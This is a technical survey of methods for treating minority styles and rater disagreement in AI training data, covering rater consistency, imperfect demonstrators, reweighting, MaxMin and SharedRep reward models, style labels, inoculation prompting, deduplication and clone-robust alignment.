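Repeated demonstrations from the same person can separate a personal style from random slips. Suppose each of the 20 people writes ten answers, and 30% of the answers are prose. If prose is a personal style, six people might always use it and 14 never. If everyone instead slips into prose 30% of the time, more than nine in ten people will write between one and five prose answers, and the chance that a given person writes all ten in prose is about six in a million.

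Some judgements fail this test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one rater saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A developer can learn almost nothing about preferences from those scores.

Consistency doesn't prove that a deviation is valid, because someone who has misread the instructions will repeat the mistake every time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe consistency as necessary for validity but not sufficient. For styles, consistency doesn't seem necessary either, since a writer may like two layouts and alternate between them.

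Checking outcomes is more direct. If lemon juice cleans kettles as well as vinegar does, it is a valid alternative, even if few people use it. Outcome checks can also expose a mistake that every demonstrator makes, which comparing demonstrators cannot. But they need a fair amount of data. For example, reliably detecting a difference between 90% and 80% success takes about 200 attempts with each method. They also have to measure everything that matters, because a method might remove the limescale but damage the kettle.

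### Asking the people who differ

Developers can also ask demonstrators why they did something. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this for a task in which people read two statements and decide whether the first makes the second true, false or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if no one who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it.

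In one pair, the first statement was that a newspaper preprint can cost as little as five or six cents, and the second was that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second statement true and another marked it false, but both later rejected their own reasoning. This left "neither" as the only remaining label, although two of the other annotators still accepted the argument for "false".

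Annotators still accepted 88.6% of their own 1,933 explanations. Of the 878 distinct labels across all pairs, 129 were errors by this definition. Removing them still left an average of 1.5 labels per pair, down from 1.76, so most of the variation did not come from mistakes that people would take back. The method can still go wrong if people abandon a defensible view after reading the others' arguments, or sincerely defend a mistake. It is also slow, since each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds.

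*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) reduced the cost by having language models write and check the explanations. The checking was needed because the models initially defended nearly every possible label. Raising the minimum score for an explanation generally brought the remaining labels closer to the choices of 100 crowdworkers, up to a cutoff of about 0.8. Stricter cutoffs moved the labels further away, and the researchers warn that such cutoffs may discard correct information. The crowdworkers also made mistakes, so matching them is only a rough standard.

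An easier question to answer is which part of the text led to a judgement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Raters labelled each post and highlighted the words behind their choice. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels, 73.1% had highlighted substantially the same words. They had apparently noticed the same thing but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful. However, the standard for "substantially" was lenient, because only 30% of the words highlighted by either rater had to be highlighted by both.

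Asking raters can also uncover shared training. In *Let's agree to disagree* (2019), two raters had labelled inconsistently, and both told the researchers that they had undergone clinical retraining. Excluding these two raters improved a model's predictions of the consensus. The retraining may have improved their judgement, though, so this result doesn't show that they were wrong.

### Learning from demonstrators of unequal skill

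Some imitation-learning methods try to find the good behaviour without asking anyone about most of the data. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that every demonstrator mixes the same two policies, one optimal and one worse:

ρᵢ(s, a) = αᵢ ρ*(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ) ρ_sub(s, a)

Here ρᵢ is the distribution of situations s and actions a in demonstrator i's recordings, and ρ* and ρ_sub are the distributions under the optimal and the worse policy. The demonstrator's skill is αᵢ, a number between 0 and 1. Skill levels are unknown at the start. The method first trains a classifier to predict who performed each action, which reveals two groups of actions that demonstrators use in different proportions. It then alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating each person's skill. The data would fit equally well if the two groups were swapped, so an expert has to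 check at least one example to establish which group is good.

The method can find good behaviour that is rare. In one experiment, six simulated demonstrators controlled a four-legged robot and took optimal actions only 5% to 15% of the time. The resulting policy earned an average reward of 5,932, compared with 1,473 for behaviour cloning and about 2 for an older method that assumes optimal actions dominate the data.

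The same assumption would lead the method to treat one of two equally good styles as worse. Suppose that six writers use lists for between 10% and 90% of their answers and prose for the rest. Their data fit the equation perfectly with either style as the optimal policy and the other as the worse one. The method will therefore treat whichever style the expert happens to check and approve as optimal. Pan and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from their model.

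The method would give the losing style a much lower reward. It rewards an action with −log(1 − f), where f is the estimated probability that the action is optimal. If f is 0.99 for lists and 0.01 for prose, lists get a reward of 4.6 and prose gets 0.01. The gap could be this large even if the writers used lists and prose equally often overall, whereas inverse reinforcement learning gave the more common route a lead of only 0.85 after a 70:30 split. Asking the expert about examples from both groups, and allowing the answer that both are good, would reveal the problem.

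### What raters are supposed to contribute

Whether a minority judgement counts as a mistake also depends on why the developer asked for judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the designers' preferences to new cases, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide. The evidence can be about a fact or about what a population prefers, and a minority judgement means something different in each case.

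| Role | What a 30% minority probably means | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Some raters have misjudged what the designers want | Check against the designers' own labels, then take the majority |
| Evidence about a fact | The minority is wrong, unless it has more expertise | Choose knowledgeable raters and check their agreement |
| Evidence about preferences | About 30% of people hold this view | Use a representative sample and keep the percentages |
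| Authority | Some legitimate decision-makers lost the vote | Use a representative sample and a fair voting rule |

Checking how far raters agree makes sense for the first two rows but not for the last two, where the developer has no reason to expect agreement. Coyne warns that developers can defeat a project's purpose by mixing the roles, for example by seeking a community's standards and then removing raters who disagree with the designers.

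Coyne puts style mainly under extension, because no fact settles which tone is right and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product addresses people. On this view, a company may choose lists even if most raters prefer prose. But if it has no preference between the two, a rater who chooses prose has made no mistake, and the company has no reason to treat that choice as noise.

### Asking whether an answer is acceptable

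Most comparison data record which answer a rater liked better, not whether the other one was acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty Malaysian participants judged which AI answers were acceptable for 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept any number of the answers. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the judges. Keeping only the top answer would have discarded the other acceptable ones. The researchers give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

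The study found two or more majority-supported answers for 79% of prompts, but participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced about 80%. Under a stricter standard of unanimous support, the study found several acceptable answers for 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance. These figures therefore don't show that participants agreed on which answers were valid. Their written reasons are better evidence, because they often reflected a coherent local or practical point of view.

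The more robust finding is that individual participants accepted more than one answer to a prompt in 70% of cases, which a forced choice would have hidden. The instructions said there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged this. Asking raters what they find acceptable would also help with lists and prose. If 70% of raters prefer lists but 95% find prose acceptable, prose is a valid minority style. If only 30% find it acceptable, its validity is in dispute.

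### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Removing raters who contradict themselves seems safer than removing those who disagree with the majority, but it can also change the outcome. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They measured each person's inconsistency on a theme, such as self-harm, with a ratio:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings

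The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These raters were also more permissive, so excluding them removed more than random noise.

Some of the changes may come simply from using fewer raters. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the consistent half and on 11 when all five came from the inconsistent half. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many changes to expect from using fewer raters alone.

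The ratio also penalises raters who distinguish between prompts on the same theme. A rater who gives a question about preventing self-harm a 10 and a request for methods a 90 will look less consistent than one who gives both a 90. If such raters are common among the more permissive half, the filter removes a careful minority view. Showing raters the same prompt twice avoids this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would raise the cost of collecting the ratings by about 5%.

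## Reweighting the data and labelling the demonstrators

A developer who decides that prose is a valid alternative still has a dataset in which 70% of the answers are lists. Reweighting makes each prose answer count for more in training, so the model uses the two layouts more evenly. Labelling marks each example with the demonstrator whose style it shows, which postpones the choice of style until someone uses the model.

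### Inverse-frequency weights and their price

Inverse-frequency weighting divides each example's loss by the share of the data that has its style. If the data is 70% lists and 30% prose, and q is the share of lists in the model's output, the layout part of the SFT loss changes from −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q) to −log q − log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 50%. To aim for a different mix, a developer can weight each style by its target share divided by its current share.

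The price is that chance has more influence on the result. Suppose that a dataset has 90 lists and 10 prose answers, and that each style should have half of a total weight of 100. Each list then gets a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56, and each prose answer gets 5. If the examples are independent and equally noisy, with variance σ², their weighted average has a variance of σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An unweighted average of n examples has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

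n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 100 examples split 90:10 between two styles and reweighted to balance them, that is 100² divided by 90 × (50/90)² + 10 × 5², or about 278, which gives 36. The weighted examples therefore average out chance only as well as 36 equally weighted ones would. Balancing a 70:30 dataset of the same size gives an effective sample size of 84, and balancing a 99:1 dataset gives about 4.

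Throwing away 80 of the 90 lists would also balance the data, but would leave only 20 examples. A milder option is to divide each example's weight by the square root of its style's share. In the 90:10 dataset, this gives prose a quarter of the total weight and keeps an effective sample size of 80.

Weighting also gives errors in the minority examples more influence. If one of the ten prose answers is wrong, balancing raises its share of the total weight from 1% to 5%. If two people wrote all ten, their other habits, such as a fondness for rhetorical questions, gain the same extra weight.

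### Letting the training loss set the weights

Giving every behaviour equal weight assumes that all are equally easy to learn. Parekh and colleagues restored most of a robot's lost skill by repeating its scarce demonstrations, but they also describe a case where this assumption fails. A robot must drop one ball into a large bin and throw another at a moving target. With equal weights, it may master the easy drop and still throw badly.

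They therefore examine methods that adjust the weights during training. If αᵢ is the weight of behaviour i, Lᵢ its current loss and Lᵢʳᵉᶠ a target loss, the quantity to work with is

Σᵢ αᵢ(Lᵢ − Lᵢʳᵉᶠ)

One step changes the weights to increase this sum, which moves weight to the behaviours furthest above their targets. The next step changes the policy to reduce it. The two steps alternate until every behaviour is equally far from its target.

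The results depend on the targets. Remix, an existing method, takes its targets from a reference policy trained on the original, unbalanced data. When the sliding door had half as many demonstrations as the drawer, a robot trained with Remix was significantly better at the door but significantly worse at the drawer than one trained on a balanced dataset.

Remix failed when some demonstrations were flawed. With two good demonstrations for every flawed one, it reduced success on all five behaviours, and the reduction was significant on four. In another test, with 60 good and 30 flawed demonstrations of picking up a block, the reference policy had a lower loss on the flawed demonstrations than on the good ones (0.52 against 0.93). The flawed demonstrations therefore had a stricter target, and Remix raised their weight from 0.33 to 0.53. When every target was set to zero, Remix still raised their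 weight to 0.50.

The researchers' own method searches for the lowest loss that each behaviour can reach. It makes a trial update to the policy using the current data weights, measures the loss on one behaviour, and adjusts the weights across the whole dataset to reduce that loss. After many repetitions, the resulting loss becomes that behaviour's target. They call this a meta-gradient method because it traces the gradient of the loss back through the policy update to the data weights.

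This method cut the weight of the flawed picking demonstrations to 0.06. The robot then picked up the block significantly more often than it did with zero targets in all three block positions, and significantly more often than it did with Remix in two of them. On the door and drawer, the differences between methods were not significant. Parekh and colleagues report that hand-chosen weights gave better results than learned ones, because a low imitation loss doesn't guarantee that the robot completes the task.

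In these experiments each behaviour had its own situations, but lists and prose are alternative ways to answer the same question, which changes the formula's result. A reference policy that writes 70% lists has a layout loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.36 on lists and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 on prose. Only a policy that also writes 70% lists meets both of these targets, so Remix would preserve the imbalance. Setting both targets to zero would produce an even split. The meta-gradient method would too, because a policy trained for either layout alone could bring its loss on that layout close to zero.

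### Why weights can lose their effect

The example weights may have no effect on a network large enough to fit every example. If each prompt has one recorded answer, the network can memorise the layouts. The loss on each prompt is smallest when the recorded layout has a probability of 1, and multiplying that loss by five doesn't move the minimum. But if the same prompt has both a list and a prose answer, no network can fit both perfectly, and the weights still determine the best mix.

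Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, demonstrated the problem with networks trained to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs. They tried weights from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights had no clear relationship to that number.

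Their explanation comes from earlier theory about linear classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, prolonged training moves it towards the position with the widest gap between them. That position depends on where the nearest examples lie, so counting an example five times doesn't shift the boundary. Removing examples can shift it, and discarding part of one class did change the networks' predictions. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, also restored some of the effect of weighting examples, but developers would have to tune the penalty to get the balance they wanted.

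Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model from Google, to recognise paraphrases. The models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so they may stop while the weights still affect the model. The drawback is that the balance then depends on when they stop as well as on the weights.

Later work explains this early effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of how weights act during training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but did not distinguish the rare ones until step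 183. With weights, it was improving evenly on all four by step 70.

In a simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it shows up in the data. A class that is R times as common is learned about √R times as fast, or roughly three times as fast for R = 10. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency roughly cancels this advantage, but the model reaches the same final state with or without the weights.

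Weights have a lasting effect when the trainable part of the network is too small to fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied networks in which developers retrain only the last layer. For two classes with bell-shaped distributions and a squared-error loss, they derive how much more weight each minority example needs for the two classes to have equal error rates:

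ρ = m + (m − 1) δ/(2π − δ)

Here π is the minority's share, m is the usual inverse-frequency ratio (1 − π)/π, and δ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of training examples. For a 10% minority, m is 9. With 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, δ is 0.1 and the weight ratio ρ is 17, nearly twice the usual ratio. Once δ reaches twice the minority's share, which is 0.2 in this case, no finite weight can equalise the errors. In tests on photographs of celebrities, smaller retraining sets likewise needed larger weights.

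Each input in all these studies had one correct class, so their results apply most directly to rare situations. When two styles are equally good, it matters more whether the data contain both styles for the same prompt. Collecting a few prose answers to prompts that already have list answers could make the effect of the weights last longer than increasing the weight on existing prose would.

### Optimising for the worst-off raters

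Reweighting comparisons can stop a majority of raters from dominating the reward model, but the model still gives each response a single score, even when raters want different things. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead train a separate reward model for each group of raters. If the groups are unknown, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

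Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximises

min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_u is the score from group u's reward model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the policy to raise it. Suppose one group scores lists 1 and prose 0, while the other does the reverse. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy writes lists half the time, even if the first group is nine times as large.

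This result requires scores that are comparable between groups. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't provide them, so the developer has to choose a common zero point. Adding 0.5 to all of the first group's scores, for example, would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but that group would look better off and the best share of lists would fall to 25%.

Chakraborty and colleagues first measured the harm from a single reward model, using raters simulated by GPT-4. When the two groups of raters were the same size, the model correctly predicted the first group's choices 70.4% of the time and the second group's 66.8% of the time. When the second group was ten times as large as the first, accuracy fell to 42.0% for the first group and rose to 71.6% for the second.

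They then trained policies and compared their answers with those of the starting model, Tülu 2 7B. For one pair of groups, the MaxMin policy won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A single-reward policy won 55.1% and 45.1% when trained on a 10:1 mix, and 56.0% and 52.0% when trained on a 1:1 mix. The 1:1 policy is the fairer comparison, because the MaxMin policy also seems to have learned from evenly split raters. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

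A small group also supplies too little data for its own reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated a smaller MaxMin experiment on film reviews and varied the minority's share of the data. The minority fared roughly as well as the majority only when its share reached about 20%. In their analysis, the error bound for a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the amount of data from that group. A group that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons therefore has an error bound ten times as large as one based on the whole dataset.

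Their remedy assumes that groups agree about many things. It describes each group's reward as

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u

The vector φ holds numerical features of the prompt and answer. The matrix B combines them into a few traits, such as conciseness, and is estimated from everyone's comparisons. Only the weights w_u on those traits are specific to group u, so far fewer numbers have to be estimated from a small group's comparisons.

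The researchers tested this on film reviews and school maths. For film reviews, both groups wanted brevity, but the minority also wanted a positive tone. In maths, both groups valued correct answers, but the minority preferred long, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the average score of the answers by the minority's standards.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
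|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training with the groups' true scores gave 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, so both methods scored considerably lower than was possible. SharedRep helped most when the minority was very small. On maths, MaxMin did better than SharedRep at minority shares of 15% and 20%, perhaps because there was then enough data to learn the minority's preferences separately. MaxMin's maths score was higher at a 1% share than at 5%, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. The review task suits SharedRep particularly well because the two groups were designed to share a preference. A minority whose tastes had little in common with the majority's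 would gain less from SharedRep.

### Labels that name the style

Even a model that splits its answers 50:50 between lists and prose gives many users the layout they didn't want. Labelling avoids this compromise by adding information about the style or its demonstrator to each training example. Without labels, the lowest possible layout loss on the 70:30 data is 0.61, which the model reaches by writing lists 70% of the time. If the examples are labelled by layout, the loss can fall to zero, because the model can learn to write lists after one label and prose after the other.

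A model trained only on labelled examples has not learned how to behave when it is used without a label. Software can supply a random label in that case. Drawing labels at the rate in the data reproduces the 70:30 split, while drawing them equally often gives an even split. Somebody still has to choose the rate, but they can change it without retraining the model.

A model may not use a label just because it is given one. Ma and colleagues trained a real robot on three tasks with about 50 demonstrations of each of two strategies, and gave the network a label for the strategy. When they requested the less favoured strategy, the robot succeeded with it in 15% of trials on one task and never on the other two. Strengthening the label's influence raised these figures to 65%, 20% and 25%. The researchers suggest that such networks learn to act on the camera images and make little use of the weaker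 signal from the label.

Their method, MOSS, uses the label to choose the random noise from which the policy builds its action. During training, each strategy gets its own region of noise, and a separate small network estimates how much the strategies differ at the current moment. The regions overlap while the strategies involve the same movements, so the robot can learn those movements from all the demonstrations. The regions move apart when the strategies diverge. Averaged over both strategies and all three tasks, the robot did what the researchers requested in 84% of trials, compared with 41% for the ordinary label. Each figure for a single strategy comes from 20 trials.

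In the simulated 10:90 test, MOSS also learned the rare route faster than a policy trained on the 10 rare demonstrations alone, most clearly when pushing a cube. Common demonstrations can therefore help a robot learn a rare style if labels distinguish the two. But someone has to define the strategies before training and request one when the robot is used. Ma and colleagues point out that changing how often the software draws from each noise region would change how often the robot uses each strategy, but they didn't test a robot that received no request.

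### Labels inferred from a user's choices

Preference data rarely includes a label for each person's taste. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, infers one from a few of a person's comparisons between answers. An encoder network turns these comparisons into a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that describes the person's taste. The reward model then scores an answer y to a prompt x as r(x, y, z), so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another. Training rewards accurate predictions of each person's choices and penalizes the encoder for moving the distribution of z away from a standard bell-shaped one.

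In simulated control tasks and on language datasets with divergent raters, the method predicted preferences more accurately than a single reward model. For a new user with no comparisons, the system has to draw z from the standard distribution or use its centre. Neither choice is necessarily neutral. For example, if people who like lists have z near −1 and those who like prose have z near 1, the centre may not describe any user.

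If the reward model can predict most choices without z, the penalty on z can also lead it to ignore z and go back to scoring responses the same way for everyone. *Swap-guided Preference Learning* (2026) reports this failure when each person supplies few comparisons, and counters it by adding invented raters whose choices are the reverse of real ones. *LoRe* (2025) is closer to SharedRep and describes each user by weights on a small set of shared reward functions.

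### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the label is an instruction that asks for the incidental trait. The developer adds it to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English without that instruction.

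Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model's general behaviour to change. Suppose a model writes lists half the time by default and 95% of the time on request. The layout loss on a list is then 0.69 without an instruction but only 0.05 with one. The method depends on the model already following the instruction and on developers having noticed the trait, so it could not have prevented ChatGPT's goblins before anyone knew about them.

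Without the instruction, an inoculated model should largely keep the habits it had before training, which may also be lopsided. But if a developer adds "Answer with a list" to the 70 lists in a 100-example dataset and leaves the 30 prose answers alone, every example without an instruction is prose, and the model may instead learn to write prose whenever nobody mentions layout. Adding a matching instruction to 55 of the lists and 15 of the prose answers would leave 15 of each without one. Those 30 examples would teach an even split, and the other 70 would teach the model to follow a request for either layout.

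## Removing duplicates and near-duplicates

Unlike reweighting and labelling, deduplication (the removal of repeated examples) doesn't require anyone to identify the style of each example, because software only has to detect that two texts are alike. It can correct an imbalance between styles if copies caused it. For example, if a dataset has 7,000 lists and 3,000 prose answers, but 4,000 of the lists are copies of the other 3,000 lists, removing the copies leaves 3,000 answers in each style. If all 7,000 lists are different, deduplication won't reduce the imbalance, and if most of the copies are prose, it will make the imbalance worse.

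### Three ways to find a copy

Exact deduplication finds identical texts. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data that computes a hash of each example and keeps one example per hash. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for any others. Changing a single word changes the hash, so this method misses copies with even trivial edits.

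Near-deduplication finds texts that share most of their wording. It breaks each text into overlapping fragments (three characters long by default in CuratorKIT) and compares the two sets of fragments, S and T, by their Jaccard similarity:

J = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

The Jaccard similarity of two texts, J, is the number of different fragments found in both divided by the number found in either. If each text has 100 different fragments and they share 95, J is 95/105, or 0.90. Developers choose a threshold, such as 0.85, above which two texts count as copies.

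A million examples form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. A method called MinHash applies a random hash function to every fragment of a text and records the lowest result. The probability that two texts have the same lowest result equals their Jaccard similarity, J, so the share of matches across 100 hash functions gives a good estimate of J. The software can then divide the 100 results into 20 bands of five and compare only texts that match on at least one whole band. The probability that two texts match on at least one band is 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰, which is over 99.9% when J is 0.85 and about 5% when J is 0.3.

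Semantic deduplication compares texts by meaning, using a neural network to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which presents a collection of prompts for image generators, treats two prompts as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.8. The researchers avoided MinHash, which compares wording, because it could have removed their machine-written prompts, which often shared a sentence pattern but differed in an important detail.

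### Effects on training

Much of the evidence comes from pretraining. Lee and colleagues made an influential case for deduplication in 2021, and later projects have tested it on their own data. *FineWeb2* (2025) compares models trained in several languages on 350 billion tokens of web text, with and without MinHash deduplication. Removing near-copies generally improved performance, but the size of the gain varied greatly between languages.

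*Primus* (2025) compares training on equal amounts of deduplicated and original text. Deduplication reduced 1.21 billion tokens about cybersecurity to 0.23 billion, and the researchers drew a random sample of the same size from the original text. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did significantly better on multiple-choice security questions after training on the deduplicated text than after training on the random sample. This is good evidence that copies waste space when a model has facts to learn, but it provides little evidence about style.

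*TuneAhead* (2026) describes a way to predict the result of fine-tuning from a short trial run. In fine-tuning datasets with more near-copies, the training loss fell less and the model's parameters moved less. This is an association, and other faults in those datasets may explain it.

The right threshold may also depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning but different wording increasingly push the models' parameters in the same direction. A paraphrase that teaches a small model something new may therefore be repetition for a large one.

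There is less evidence on preference data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) suggests that HelpSteer, the dataset used earlier to measure typicality bias, may give a weaker training signal because some of its comparisons pair nearly identical answers. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, advises against repeating prompts in DPO data because adding repeated prompts with varied answers did not necessarily improve results. Following that advice could reduce stylistic variety, since several answers to one prompt are the clearest sign that more than one is good.

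### Why a common format survives

Deduplication will normally keep a thousand bulleted answers to a thousand different questions, because none of the three methods would identify them as duplicates. The answers have different hashes, share few fragments apart from the bullets and some common words, and differ widely in meaning. A majority style spread across different answers therefore remains the majority style.

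Deduplication software may keep only one of a list and a prose answer with the same content, because the two share most of their words and nearly all of their meaning. If a group of near-duplicates contains seven lists and three prose versions, choosing one at random keeps a list 70% of the time. Over many such groups, the split stays at about 70:30, but the dataset no longer shows that both layouts suit the same question, so a model can memorise one layout per prompt. Deduplicating lists and prose separately would avoid this loss.

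### When a copy is a vote

Some copies are collected by accident, but others record the choices of different people. If 14 of 20 people answer "Use vinegar" and six answer "Use lemon juice", exact deduplication leaves one of each answer and hides that most people chose vinegar. It would similarly distort the survey responses that Skobelev and colleagues used to test whether models match human proportions.

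Comparison data can lose votes in the same way. *CuratorKIT* hashes each preference pair using the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice. Suppose 100 raters compare the same list with the same prose answer and 70 choose the list. Deduplication would reduce the 100 records to two, one for each choice, and the fitted lead for lists would fall from 0.85 to zero. A 99:1 vote would also become a tie. Including the rater's identity in the hash would keep every vote while removing records that the software saved twice by mistake.

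Copy counts can be useful even for web pages. After deduplication, the FineWeb2 team repeated some documents based on how many copies of each there had originally been. This helped even in languages where deduplication alone had brought little or no improvement.

### How copies change the scores of other answers

An answer can also appear in many different comparisons. Each pair then has its own hash, so exact deduplication of the pairs leaves the repeated answer in place. This matters because a reward model's scores depend on which other answers are in the pool. The average win rate of answer x among m answers is

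W(x) = (1/m) Σ P(x beats y)

The sum runs over every answer y in the pool, and x's comparison with itself counts as one half. Halpern and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by W if each answer can have its own score and the win rates for all pairs are known. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate.

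The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, produces the same ranking. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank lower, so the presence of a losing candidate can change who wins. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins by seven points to six, although most people like blue best. Without green, blue would win by three points to two.

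Copies of a losing answer can have the same effect. Suppose that two equally large groups of raters rank four answers from best to worst:

- The first group ranks them A, C, B, D.
- The second group ranks them B, D, A, C.

All raters prefer A to C and B to D, and they split evenly on every other pair. A and B therefore each have an average win rate of (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/4, or 0.625. If the model that writes the candidate answers happens to produce eight extra copies of C, A beats all nine and its average rises to 10.5/12, or 0.875. B beats each copy only half the time, so its average falls to 6.5/12, or 0.542.

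The fitted score of A is now about 1.98 higher than that of B, so the reward model would predict that 88% of raters prefer A, although they still split evenly. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy would write A about seven times as often as B if the reference policy wrote both equally often.

Copies don't cause this distortion when one score per answer accurately describes the raters' choices. If raters choose lists over prose 70% of the time and have no other preferences, lists score 0.85 higher whether the pool contains one list or a hundred. In the four-answer example, no set of scores can reproduce all the votes, so the fitted scores only approximate them, and adding copies changes the approximation.

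With limited data, copies can matter even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study public leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes between pairs of answers. A developer who submits the same model twice gets two chances at a lucky set of votes. Hays, Li and colleagues prove that this can improve the developer's chance of coming first, although the advantage disappears with unlimited votes.

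*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested how much copies can change rankings, using more than 100,000 real votes on 55 models from the leaderboard LMArena. For each model, the study added ten simulated copies of whichever other model helped it most. One model rose from 19th to 4th, though most gains were smaller. Giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight but slightly increased the average gain, from 2.74 to 2.81. Because the study ranked whole models, it shows that the fitting method is sensitive to copies but doesn't measure how often copies distort reward models.

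### Weighting answers by similarity

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose keeping near-copies but making them share their influence. They represent each answer as a point in a space of possible answers. An answer's weight w(x) is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Answers in crowded areas therefore tend to get little weight. The method then chooses the scores r that minimise

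−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x beats y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

The first sum runs over pairs of answers, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The second term, with strength λ, keeps the scores from growing without limit. The fitted scores rank answers by a weighted average win rate, in which an opponent with twice the weight counts twice as much. If the nine copies of C together had the weight of one answer, A and B would both return to 0.625.

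The researchers illustrate the weights with three answers at corners of a square. The answers at (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have a weight of 0.375, and the one at (1, 0) has 0.25. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 for (0, 0) and 0.24 for (1, 0).

Procaccia and colleagues call such near-copies approximate clones and prove that their method is robust to them. For any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ. The scores of the two near-copies also differ by at most δ. The standard fit doesn't have this property, and in their counterexample, adding a single exact copy changes which answer ranks first.

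The proof assumes that each rater values nearby answers almost equally and that the data give the true win rate for every pair. Real datasets often contain only one comparison per answer, because a model writes new answers each time. The researchers suggest grouping similar answers first, so each group has more comparisons.

Their case study used GPT-4o-mini both to write descriptions of Paris and to play the raters. The descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and three types of simulated rater had different tastes:

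| Share of raters | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

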